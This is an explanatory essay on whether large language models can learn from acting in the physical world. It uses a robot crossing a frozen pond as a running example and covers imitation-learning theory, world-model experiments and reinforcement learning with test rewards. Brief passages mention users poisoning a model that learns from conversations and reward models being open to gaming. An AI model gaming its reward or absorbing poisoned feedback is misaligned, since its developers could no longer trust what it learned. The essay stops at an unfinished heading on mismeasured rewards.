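# Can large language models learn from real-world interaction, and does it matter for robots and war?

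## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to answer questions, reason and act. Most now take images as well as text. LLMs run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and engineers have also connected them to software tools, robots and military information systems. People disagree about how useful LLMs can be for tasks that require acting in the physical world. Some researchers and commentators argue that a system that is trained on recorded text and stops learning once it is in use will be of limited help with such tasks, and some of them consider war the extreme case.

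The argument contains several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. Stating them exactly takes some knowledge of how developers make an LLM and what happens when someone uses it.

### How developers make a model and how people use it

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and the weights together hold what the network has learned. They start out random. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a computer passes recorded data through the network, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the right token would have scored higher. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, so developers cannot use only vetted material. Even an LLM meant for an army needs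 recipes, romance novels and everyday online chatter alongside its military documents, according to the 2024 essay *Why the Military Can't Trust AI*.

Developers then adjust the weights again in post-training, using examples of good answers, people's ratings and tasks with checkable results. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward.

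Developers then release the model and usually stop changing its weights. Telling a chatbot that it did well has no effect on them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's account from January 2026, explains. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new material tends to destroy older abilities. Another is safety, since malicious users could teach a model to be racist if it learned from every conversation. A third is bureaucratic. After release, a model accumulates test reports, security reviews and outside approvals that all refer to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights leads to what *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls "loss of certification".

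A model therefore receives whatever is particular to a user's task through its context window, the text, images and notes it can take into account at one time. By early 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens; two million is about 25 novels. Corrections or examples in the window often improve the model's output without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model processes this material afresh at every request and the system discards it afterwards.

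An LLM by itself only produces output. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The Australian Army Research Centre describes such agents, in which an LLM turns a plain-language order into instructions that other machines can process, or into code that runs a program.

Suppose someone puts an LLM in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and tells it to drive to a red post on the far side of a frozen pond. The harness takes a picture, places it in the context window with the instruction and a log of the moves so far, and requests the next command. The model outputs one speed for the left wheels and one for the right. The harness sends these to the motors, waits half a second and repeats the loop. On a dry floor, a given pair of speeds moves the robot a predictable distance. On ice, the wheels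 slip by an amount that depends on the tyres, the load, the temperature and the state of the surface, and the robot may spin or slide past the post.

### The five premises

The case against relying on an LLM here runs as follows.

1. LLMs learn from records that people made, not from acting.
2. They have no goal in the world against which an action can be right or wrong.
3. Their weights do not change in use, so they do not keep what experience teaches.
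4. They need far more data than physical experience can supply.
5. Physical work, and war above all, depends on learning from interaction, which means acting, observing the result, and acting better afterwards because of it.

From these, proponents conclude that LLMs will be of limited use in physical work and in war.

A model's training text contains a good deal about ice, including drivers' handbooks, accident reports and physics lessons. People wrote all of it, about other vehicles on other surfaces, and none of it came from the model turning a wheel and sliding. *Echo* (2026), a paper on training agents from their own use, describes a "fundamental ceiling" whereby a system trained on a fixed stock of human data is limited to what its demonstrators could do. The premise that models learn from records rather than from their own actions fits pretraining exactly. It fits post-training less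 well, because reinforcement learning does involve acting. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers turning the results of a model's own actions, including robot movements, into new training data. A proponent can answer that solving programming tasks on a server is still very different from driving on a frozen pond.

The premise about goals comes mainly from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who argued it in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Pretraining measures success by whether the network predicted the next recorded token, not by whether the robot reached the red post. When the robot slides into a snowbank, the harness adds a picture of snow to the context window, but the pretraining objective doesn't mark the outcome as bad. Engineers can add a reward for reaching the post. The dispute is over whether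 that added goal gives a network trained by prediction something to learn from in the open world, where most results come without a score.

With fixed weights, the robot would repeat its first-day mistakes on the second day. After it slides twenty times on the first afternoon, the context window holds a log of the slides, and the model may begin to slow the robot before each turn. But if someone then switches the robot off, the harness opens an empty window the next morning, and the robot slides on the first turn as it did at the start. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, 2026) describes the same pattern in office work, where an agent that resolves a difficult request today "starts from zero when it recurs ...".

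The obvious remedy is to have the harness save a note ("brake early, drifts left") and load it the next day. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build up such a store, treats the notes as part of the learner, so the policy (the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does) can change even though the LLM does not. Critics see the notes as a workaround. An article in Transformer compares a model with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, makes a more technical distinction in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast. He says that more context changes the model's state, while learning, as he uses the word, also has to update the weights. Javed grants exceptions, such as the code editor Cursor, whose maker updates its autocomplete model with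 data from many users at once. Liu (2026) presents a newer challenge in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*.

The premise about data concerns sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023) that an LLM often has to process thousands of documents on a topic before it begins to understand it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

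A robot gathers experience more slowly than a computer processes text. If it drives day and night and each turn takes ten seconds, it makes 8,640 turns a day. Even at a generous thousand tokens of record per turn, it would need more than 400 years to match the 1.4 trillion tokens on which, by Lee's account, the company DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model. A hundred robots pooling their records would need a little over four years. But this comparison overstates how much experience a robot needs, because a model that already has general abilities needs to learn only what is new about the ice. The premise depends on how much that is, which nobody can work out by reasoning alone.

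A simulator could supply turns faster. In the conversation that Sequoia Capital published, Sutton objects that no simulation captures how a machine interacts with its surroundings, down to "the friction and wear in the motors".

The last premise is that the work requires the robot to find out how the surface behaves by driving on it, because no record exists of this pond on this morning and the surface changes with every pass of the wheels. In war, an opponent also watches how the robot moves and alters the surface on purpose. Lee's Understanding AI essay makes the military point with the saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy.

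The premises depend on one another. Fixed weights matter little if developers can give a model enough practice on ice before release and the pond resembles the ice it practised on. They also matter little if the model can use the log in its context window to correct its steering within a single afternoon, since it then loses only those corrections overnight. The claim about data is needed to rebut the suggestion that developers should simply train the model on more physical experience. Even if all four claims about LLMs are true, the conclusion may not follow for a particular job. A robot that carries boxes across a level warehouse floor may never meet a surface that its training did not cover, and a staff officer who wants a forty-page order condensed to two pages does not need a model that learns from the battlefield.

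### Who holds the view, and how strongly

Sutton and Javed make the general argument. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from experience as they run. Lee has argued along similar lines about war, as have Aaron Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, who hold that commercial AI cannot replicate the art of command, according to *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*. On the other side, Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas of the AI company Anthropic expect the problem of learning in use to be solved fairly soon. The writers Nathan Lambert and Zvi Mowshowitz doubt that it matters so much. Lambert argues that scaling up present systems should produce something indistinguishable from human learning, while Mowshowitz argues that models would transform the world without it.

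Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same words for two different claims. The strong claim is that LLMs cannot learn outside text, so the model's steering never improves beyond its training, however many laps the robot drives. The weak claim is that LLMs can learn there, but only slowly, temporarily or at great expense. The steering may take too many laps to improve, revert when the log is gone, or improve permanently only after expensive retraining.

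Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, comes close to the strong reading. Continual learning usually means lasting improvement during use, without losing earlier abilities. Byrnes calls it "real" only when an update rule permanently changes the weights, and doubts that text in a context window can substitute for this. In the discussion under the post, Byrnes imagines an LLM trained on data with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because every sentence in them relies on concepts missing from the weights, and reading the books does not change the weights.

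One commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* replied that a model can write explanations and build on them, so that its notes serve the same purpose as changed weights, but conceded that current models do this badly. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from the same circle of writers, goes further, arguing that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The thought experiment is also less relevant to the pond than to mathematics, because ice, slipping and braking are familiar concepts in the training text. The model lacks a few facts about this robot and this surface, and the speed to act on them.

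Patel's view is a good example of the weak reading. Patel (2025), *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, calls the lack of continual learning a "huge bottleneck" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. By December 2025, Patel was predicting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that laboratories would make partial progress within a year and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

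The two readings need different tests. One clear case of a model steering better on ice because of what happened on the ice would refute the strong reading. No number of such cases would be enough to refute the weak reading, which is about how many attempts the improvement took, how long it lasted and what resources it used. Whether those quantities are acceptable depends on the job. A skill that vanishes overnight is useless to a robot that patrols the pond all winter, but good enough for one that has to cross it once.

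## What text can teach about the physical world

The first premise is that LLMs learn from records people made, not from acting. How much this matters depends on what the records leave out. Text can leave out facts, skills and knowledge of what an action would cause.

Some facts, such as the thickness of the ice on the pond this morning, are missing from the training text because nobody wrote them down. A human driver arriving at the pond for the first time doesn't know them either. Both the driver and the robot have to look or measure, and a camera picture or a log of wheel slip in the context window often supplies the missing facts.

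Skills are harder to put into text because people can have them without being able to describe them. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) that picking up a coffee mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup. He adds that a person with a sore knee walks a little differently without thinking about it. Few people could write down what they changed, but a recording of the movement can capture more than a sentence can. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is hard to specify but easy to demonstrate.

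Knowing what people usually observe is different from knowing what would happen if one acted. Drivers on ice brake hard mostly when they are already losing control, so hard braking and crashes appear together in accident reports. A network that learns to continue such reports will correctly predict a crash after the words "braked hard". But a robot needs to predict whether braking hard now would stop it sooner, and the reports mix the effect of braking with the drivers' reasons for doing it. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robot models, between predicting the future to reproduce observed behaviour and predicting it to compare the consequences of specified actions.

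Text contains some knowledge of the consequences of actions. Engineers publish the results of braking tests in which they change one thing at a time. A physics textbook describes what a force will do to a mass, whoever applies it. An LLM can learn all this secondhand.

### How a copier's mistakes compound

Imitation learning means learning a task from an expert's behaviour, and theorists have worked out what a learner loses when it has only records of that behaviour. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, developers train a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Pretraining a language model has the same form, with human writers as the experts and the next token as the action.

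Suppose an expert has driven the robot across the pond many times, taking T steps each time, and a network trained on the recordings picks a different action from the expert in a fraction e of the recorded situations. If a wrong action had no effect on later situations, the network would make about eT mistakes per crossing. But a wrong action changes what comes next. After a slide, the robot points at the snowbank at an angle that appears in no recording, because the expert never slid there. The network has no example to follow, so it is likely to err again.

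Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state as follows:

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + eT²

Here J is the total cost of a run, and each step costs between 0 and 1. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 0.001 × 100 × 100 = 10. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps gives an average of 0.1 mistakes per run as long as the network stays on the expert's path. In the worst case, all of these mistakes happen on the first step. One run in ten then starts with a mistake and never recovers, so all 100 of its steps are wrong, and the average over all runs is 10 bad steps.

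Ross and colleagues also cite a less extreme example by Kääriäinen (2006). A predictor trains on sequences with the correct previous item always in view, and then has to run on its own output, much as an LLM does when it writes. Its expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / (4e) + 1/2

which comes to about 4.7 for the same e and T.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers train a first network on the expert's runs and let it drive. The expert then states the right action for every situation that the network reached, including the bad ones. The developers add these answers to the data, train a new network on all of it, and repeat. The extra cost is then at most about ueT. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and e is now the error rate in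 the situations that the network reaches itself. Only the network's own driving can supply data on those situations. If u is 1, the limit for the 100-step crossing is 0.1 instead of 10. For a crossing of 1,000 steps it is 1 instead of 1,000, which would be every step of the run.

An expert's corrections help only if the robot can recover from its mistakes. If it falls through the ice on the first step, the other 99 fail whatever the expert does, so u is about 100 and the limit goes back up to 10. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves more generally that, without further assumptions, no method avoids the growth with T² in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert throughout. Where recovery is possible, DAgger works well. Ross and colleagues got better results from it than from earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing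 Super Mario Bros., and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method for robots.

### When copying is enough

These limits describe the worst case, and later theory has narrowed the conditions under which it arises. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed whole runs instead of single steps. They assumed that the network trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action, that it uses the same weights at every step, and that it is capable of representing the expert's rule exactly. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the extra cost from pure copying then grows as

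T × log(number of candidate policies) / (number of demonstrations)

and so in proportion to T, not T². Under these assumptions, consulting the expert during practice brings no general improvement.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider, scaling scores so that long and short tasks were comparable. The gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's did not widen as the tasks got longer. Length also made little difference in simplified experiments with text generation. The gap can still grow with the square of the task length (T²) when the expert's choices are partly random, or when the learner needs a separate rule for each step.

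Pretraining an LLM satisfies the assumptions about the loss and the shared weights. For a robot, the doubtful assumption is that the network can represent the expert's rule. A human driver can feel through the seat when the wheels begin to slip, and a network that receives only camera pictures cannot reproduce a rule that depends on that feeling, however many demonstrations it gets. In experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), where the learner saw only part of the situation, copying got markedly worse as the tasks got longer. The cause was more likely the learner's inability to represent the expert's rule than a lack of examples.

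Physical actions are also harder to copy exactly. An LLM picks from a finite list of tokens, so it can often match the expert exactly, but a network that outputs wheel speeds is almost always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with such actions the error of a smooth, deterministic copy can grow exponentially with T, even when the expert is simple and the machine is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two machines that respond differently to the same command. The demonstrations do not show which one the learner is driving, and any policy that imitates the expert well on both will destabilise one. A theorem in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) allows the error to double with every step, and at that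 rate an error of 0.001 passes 1 after ten steps.

Developers can reduce this growth without letting the robot practise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that it helps to have the network output several actions at once (action chunking) or to use policies that can choose among quite different actions in the same situation. Plain copying also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. For the pond, the expert would have to slide on purpose and record the recoveries. If the machine is unstable and the expert recorded only smooth crossings, no method that learns from those recordings alone avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The premise is therefore much stronger for balance and steering than for anything a model does by choosing words.

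### Whether predicting a record reveals the law behind it

A network that has learned only to copy an expert's actions has nothing to guide it once it leaves the expert's path. If it had also learned how ice and wheels behave, it could work out how to recover from a position it had never seen. Much therefore depends on whether training a network to predict records also gives it a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of its own actions.

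In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT tested this with planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position by fitting ellipses, and Isaac Newton later found the law of force that explains the ellipses and much else. The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote out the positions as 20 billion tokens. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict the next token. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

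They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in simulated systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. On five samples of those predictions, the program returned five different formulas, all wrong. One left out distance and made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When they gave a simple comparison method the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had piecemeal rules of thumb that predicted orbits well but didn't help with a new question about the same orbits.

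In a small additional experiment, three LLMs from 2025 received ten of the 450 forces for each of five solar systems and had to supply the rest. Most of their answers were poor. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and the developers have since replaced all three models, so the result is weak evidence about LLMs in late 2026.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford (2026) attributed much of the main result to how the experiment presented the orbits. The original had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. When they gave a network plain numbers instead, its small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely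 fixed this, because the network then learned to predict from slightly wrong positions, much as a DAgger learner trains on situations off the expert's path.

Even then, a network given 100 past positions fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. Its internal activity encoded the ellipse's shape almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force only approximately (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues gave it only two past positions, which is all Newton's law requires, it encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999. The ellipse-fitting network also predicted better over long stretches, so training for accurate prediction would not favor the law. The researchers chose the two-position limit because they already knew the physics, and they used a simpler version of the orbit data. Their experiment shows that a transformer can learn a law from records, but with help that nobody could give for an unknown law.

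Experiments with the board game Othello gave more support to learning by prediction. The network in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained only on lists of moves, such as "A4", with no rules and no picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, although Othello has far too many possible games to memorise. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) presented evidence that the network's internal activity encodes the state of the board in a form that a simple linear formula can extract.

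Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks, with more mixed results. Their transformer's first choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But when they trained it on small new tasks that depended on the board, it tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. It had kept the information about the board that it needed to predict moves. This still helped it judge whether black or white had more discs, which it did correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network that started from scratch.

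So networks build internal models from records, and what goes into those models depends on what the networks have to predict. Othello is also an easy case, because the list of moves determines the position of every disc. But a written account of a drive across a frozen pond leaves out nearly everything that determined where the car went.

### The case for world models, and what LLMs now train on

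Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, two of the best-known researchers in computer vision, have each founded a company on the view that physical competence needs a different kind of model. LeCun left Meta, where he had led AI research, and started AMI Labs. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), he says that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone. At twelve waking hours a day, that is roughly 1.6 million bytes a second. LeCun grants that much of this visual data is redundant, but says it is dense with information about gravity, motion and objects.

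LeCun also argues that video is harder to predict than text. A language model can score every possible next word because the list is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and a system that tries to predict each pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of the scene and leaves out details that nobody could foresee, such as where each droplet lands when a bottle falls. According to Brown University (2026), he told an audience there that a model that predicts the state of the world after an action can be used for planning. A robot with such a model could compare braking now with braking later before doing either.

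LeCun often cites the absence of fully self-driving cars as proof that LLMs do not understand the physical world, and IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he did so again in Seoul in October 2026. This is weak evidence about what models can learn from text, because developers train self-driving systems on camera and sensor data.

Li, who created the image collection ImageNet and co-founded World Labs, made the case in *From Words to Worlds* (2025) with examples such as catching a thrown set of keys and firefighters coordinating in a collapsing building through gestures and shared instinct. Li argues that a world model must generate consistent scenes, accept many kinds of input, and output the next state of the world given an action. In a later essay, which O'Brien describes, Li separates renderers, which make worlds that look right, from simulators, which reproduce their physical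 structure, and planners, which predict what a robot should do. Li doubts that renderers can teach robots much, so a realistic video of ice may be a poor guide to stopping on it.

Companies' own documents show that LLM developers no longer rely on text alone, although Brown University's account quotes LeCun as saying that they tend to ignore images, video and audio. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a model that takes in text, audio, images and video. A summary of the training data for Google's Gemma 4, held by the research group AIAL, lists images, audio and video in pretraining and reinforcement-learning data in post-training. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) described a model that generates video as well as training on it. Li's list of failures, which includes estimating distances and finding a way through a maze, describes the models of 2025.

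LeCun's better objection to these models is that cutting images into tokens and mixing them with text loses most of what matters about the physical world. Li similarly argues that turning space into one- or two-dimensional sequences makes it needlessly hard to count the chairs in a short video. The orbit experiments give the objection some support, since using 7,000 bins spoiled the network's map of space. But the damage seems repairable, because Liu and colleagues got a far better map in a simplified version of the task by using only 128 bins.

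Video supplies only some of the missing knowledge. It shows how a car slides and how a hand tilts a cup, but not how hard the hand grips. It also records what other people chose to do, so a model that watches drivers brake has the same trouble separating cause from circumstance as one that reads about them. If we count only what LeCun's four-year-old sees, the child has the same problem, but children can also learn about causes by pushing things over.

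Unlike video, computer tasks in post-training let a model run its own programs and learn from the situations it produces, as a DAgger learner does. This is easier to learn in software because the same command usually gives the same result and the model can start again after a failure. Interactive games such as ARC-AGI-3 directly test whether the habit of trying, checking and correcting carries over to unfamiliar settings. Learning about force and balance requires data from machines that touch things. Developers of robot models collect this data from human demonstrations and from the robots themselves.

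## Whether a language model has a goal it can learn from

A model that runs its own programs can learn from the results only if some results count as better than others. The second premise is that LLMs have no goal in the outside world that would make one result better than another. Richard Sutton argued for this premise in the September 2025 interview with Patel, starting from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

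In reinforcement learning, the reward is the goal, and the right action is the one that brings more of it. The reward can be almost anything, such as winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. A system with a reward can also test whether a belief is right by acting on it and seeing what reward it gets. Sutton argues that predicting text provides no such goal: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." In his view, a system that has no effect on the world has no goal, and without a goal no output is better than another. After release, nothing establishes whether the model's answer to a user was right. Sutton adds that the model will not be surprised by whatever the user does next, meaning that it makes no adjustment.

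On the pond, a reinforcement learner that hit the snowbank would get no reward for that run and would become less likely to take the turn so fast, but a language model gets no such signal in pretraining.

Sutton had already set out an alternative with David Silver, a former student who worked on the Go program AlphaGo. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes agents that learn from one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, and that plan with a world model they correct as they go. The agents' rewards would be grounded, meaning they come from the environment. The usual alternative is called human prejudgement, where an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, someone who approves of a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward.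 Silver and Sutton expect prejudgement to limit performance, because a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters don't appreciate.

They take a more favorable view of LLMs than Sutton did in the interview. They write that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation, and they count adaptation within the context window as a form of reinforcement learning if the feedback comes from the environment.

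### Prediction error as a correction

Patel objected that pretraining does correct the network, because the weights change according to the size of each prediction error. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he went further and described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long.

The mathematics largely supports this. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the token that actually follows. Pretraining moves the weights in the direction that raises log p. Suppose instead that the network picked a token at random according to its own probabilities and received a reward of 1 if it matched the record and 0 otherwise. Its average reward would be p, so training would move the weights in the direction that raises p. The gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase, obeys

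gradient of p = p × gradient of log p

so both methods push the weights the same way and differ only in strength. The difference in strength matters a great deal when the network is badly wrong. If it gives the right token a probability of one in 10,000, trial and error finds that token once in 10,000 tries and learns nothing from the rest. Pretraining corrects the network the first time.

Training does correct the model, but by comparing its guess with what a person wrote. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. Patel accepts in his later essay that the next token is not ground truth. The text was written before the model made its guess, so it cannot be a consequence of that guess.

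### Pretraining as a starting point

Patel's stronger argument is that developers can add goals to a network that has already learned from text. Sutton rejected this too. He said prior knowledge is a first guess about some truth, and pretraining defines no truth to guess at. Patel answers that whether pretraining counts as prior knowledge matters less than whether a model of people makes it easier to learn from real outcomes afterwards. Reinforcement learning has produced models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel argues that nobody could have trained such a model from scratch.

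As the one-in-10,000 example shows, a reward for success teaches nothing until the system succeeds at least occasionally. A network that has learned from millions of programs will sometimes write one that works, while a network with random weights will output gibberish however long it runs. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a post reproduced by MarketNews that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." Animals are born with a good deal already in place because of evolution, which developers have no practical way to rerun.

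Sutton grants that starting from human knowledge need not do harm, but says that in practice it always has, because researchers become attached to it and then lose to methods that learn from experience. His favourite example is Go. AlphaGo, which began with records of human games, played better than any person, and its successor AlphaZero played better still without them. Patel concludes from the same history that human data is harmless and merely stops helping at a large enough scale. Go is a poor guide to learning in the real world, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who won, which let AlphaZero begin with random play. Silver and Sutton concede that systems of this kind never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones.

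The disagreement had narrowed by 2026. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Khurram Javed called post-training "fine". They still object that the weights stop changing after release, which is the third premise.

### How post-training supplies a goal

Programming is the clearest example of how reinforcement learning works in post-training. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, each programming task is a folder with a written instruction, a description of the computer environment to set up, and a test script. Many of the tasks come from changes that programmers proposed to public software projects. The tests for these tasks fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed.

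The harness starts an isolated copy of the environment and gives the model the instruction. The model opens files, runs the program, reads the error message, edits a line and tries again, often for more than a hundred steps. When the model stops, the harness copies in the tests and runs them. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for individual steps.

The training procedure then has to turn these ones and zeros into changes in the weights. In a common method, the model attempts each task several times. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two pass, for an average reward of 0.25. The procedure subtracts the average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure, and moves the weights in the direction

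sum over all attempts of (reward − average) × gradient of log(probability of the attempt)

This makes everything the model did in the two successful attempts more likely, including any pointless commands, and everything in the other six less likely. Over many tasks, the effect on pointless commands tends to cancel out because they also appear in failures. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the weights don't change. This is a good reason to remove tasks that are far too easy or too hard, as *SWE-Universe* (2026) did before training. With pass or fail as the only reward, one of its models rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on a test of repairing real software in several programming languages.

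The premise fails here because the program runs or crashes regardless of what anyone expected, and the model's own actions produced the result. Silver and Sutton themselves cite work of this kind as an early sign of the change they want. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

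Sutton conceded to Patel that in mathematics the models "are in some way given that goal to find the proof". He called mathematics a special case, because a proof only works out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. Programming falls between the two. In principle, source code determines what a program will do, but a model repairing a large, unfamiliar program usually has to run it to find out.

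### One verdict at the end of a long run

A pass or a fail after a hundred steps carries very little information. Patel puts it at roughly one bit for an episode that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. At a pass rate of one in four, the exact figure is 0.81 bits. Each result also takes a lot of resources to produce, because the harness has to start a fresh environment and run a set of tests. *Rufus-Air* used only about 4,000 such tasks.

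Sutton described a way to spread out a late reward, which he helped to invent, called temporal difference learning. The system learns a value function V, an estimate of how much reward is still to come from a given situation. After each action it computes

error = reward received + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

and uses the error to reinforce or discourage that action immediately. Suppose the robot's chance of reaching the red post is 0.6 before a turn and 0.2 after it slides. No reward has arrived, so the error is 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the turn gets the blame while the run is still going. Sutton applies the same idea to someone who spends ten years building a company and learns from each sign of progress. But the system has to learn V from rewards that do eventually arrive. The method spreads a verdict over the steps that led to it and cannot supply one where there is none.

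### Where verdicts are scarce, slow or disputed

A model's work in mathematics and programming is often easy to check, but not always. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes test-based rewards as effective where good tests exist and weaker where tests are incomplete or take a lot of work to write. People also have to build the practice tasks. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that do this one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this approach would be pointless if a system that learns as people do were close.

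Many tasks have no test. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the examples of medical advice and explaining an area of research. Developers have two main substitutes. They can collect people's preferences between answers and train a second network to predict them, which *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes as effective but expensive and open to gaming. Or they can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how another LLM checks each criterion and the results are combined into a single number. Both methods are prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense, because the judge scores an answer without observing its effects, such as whether a patient given medical advice recovers.

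Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence comes from a test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents received the central question of each of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may favour their own approach to a question. Still, agents that handle the engineering but fall short on judgement are what one would expect if models improve most on tasks that training can score.

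Some physical tasks have clear goals. A camera can show whether the robot has reached the red post, which is as clear a result as whether a program passes its tests. But physical attempts take longer to collect. Suppose developers wanted eight attempts at each of 4,000 different crossings, at one minute per attempt. A single robot would need 22 days without a break, even if somebody could carry it back to the start instantly, while a server can run thousands of programming attempts at once. Finding out whether a new drug works, one of Silver and Sutton's examples, takes far longer, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI progress.

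Other tasks never get an agreed verdict. A staff officer who asks for a two-page summary of a forty-page order can judge whether it reads well, but whether it kept what mattered depends on what the units later needed. In battle, it may never become clear whether a plan was good. Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of signals, from heart rates and exam results to sales and energy use, and that a network could learn which of them to combine for a given user's goal. They don't show that the combination would represent what the user wants.

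### When the reward measures the wrong thing

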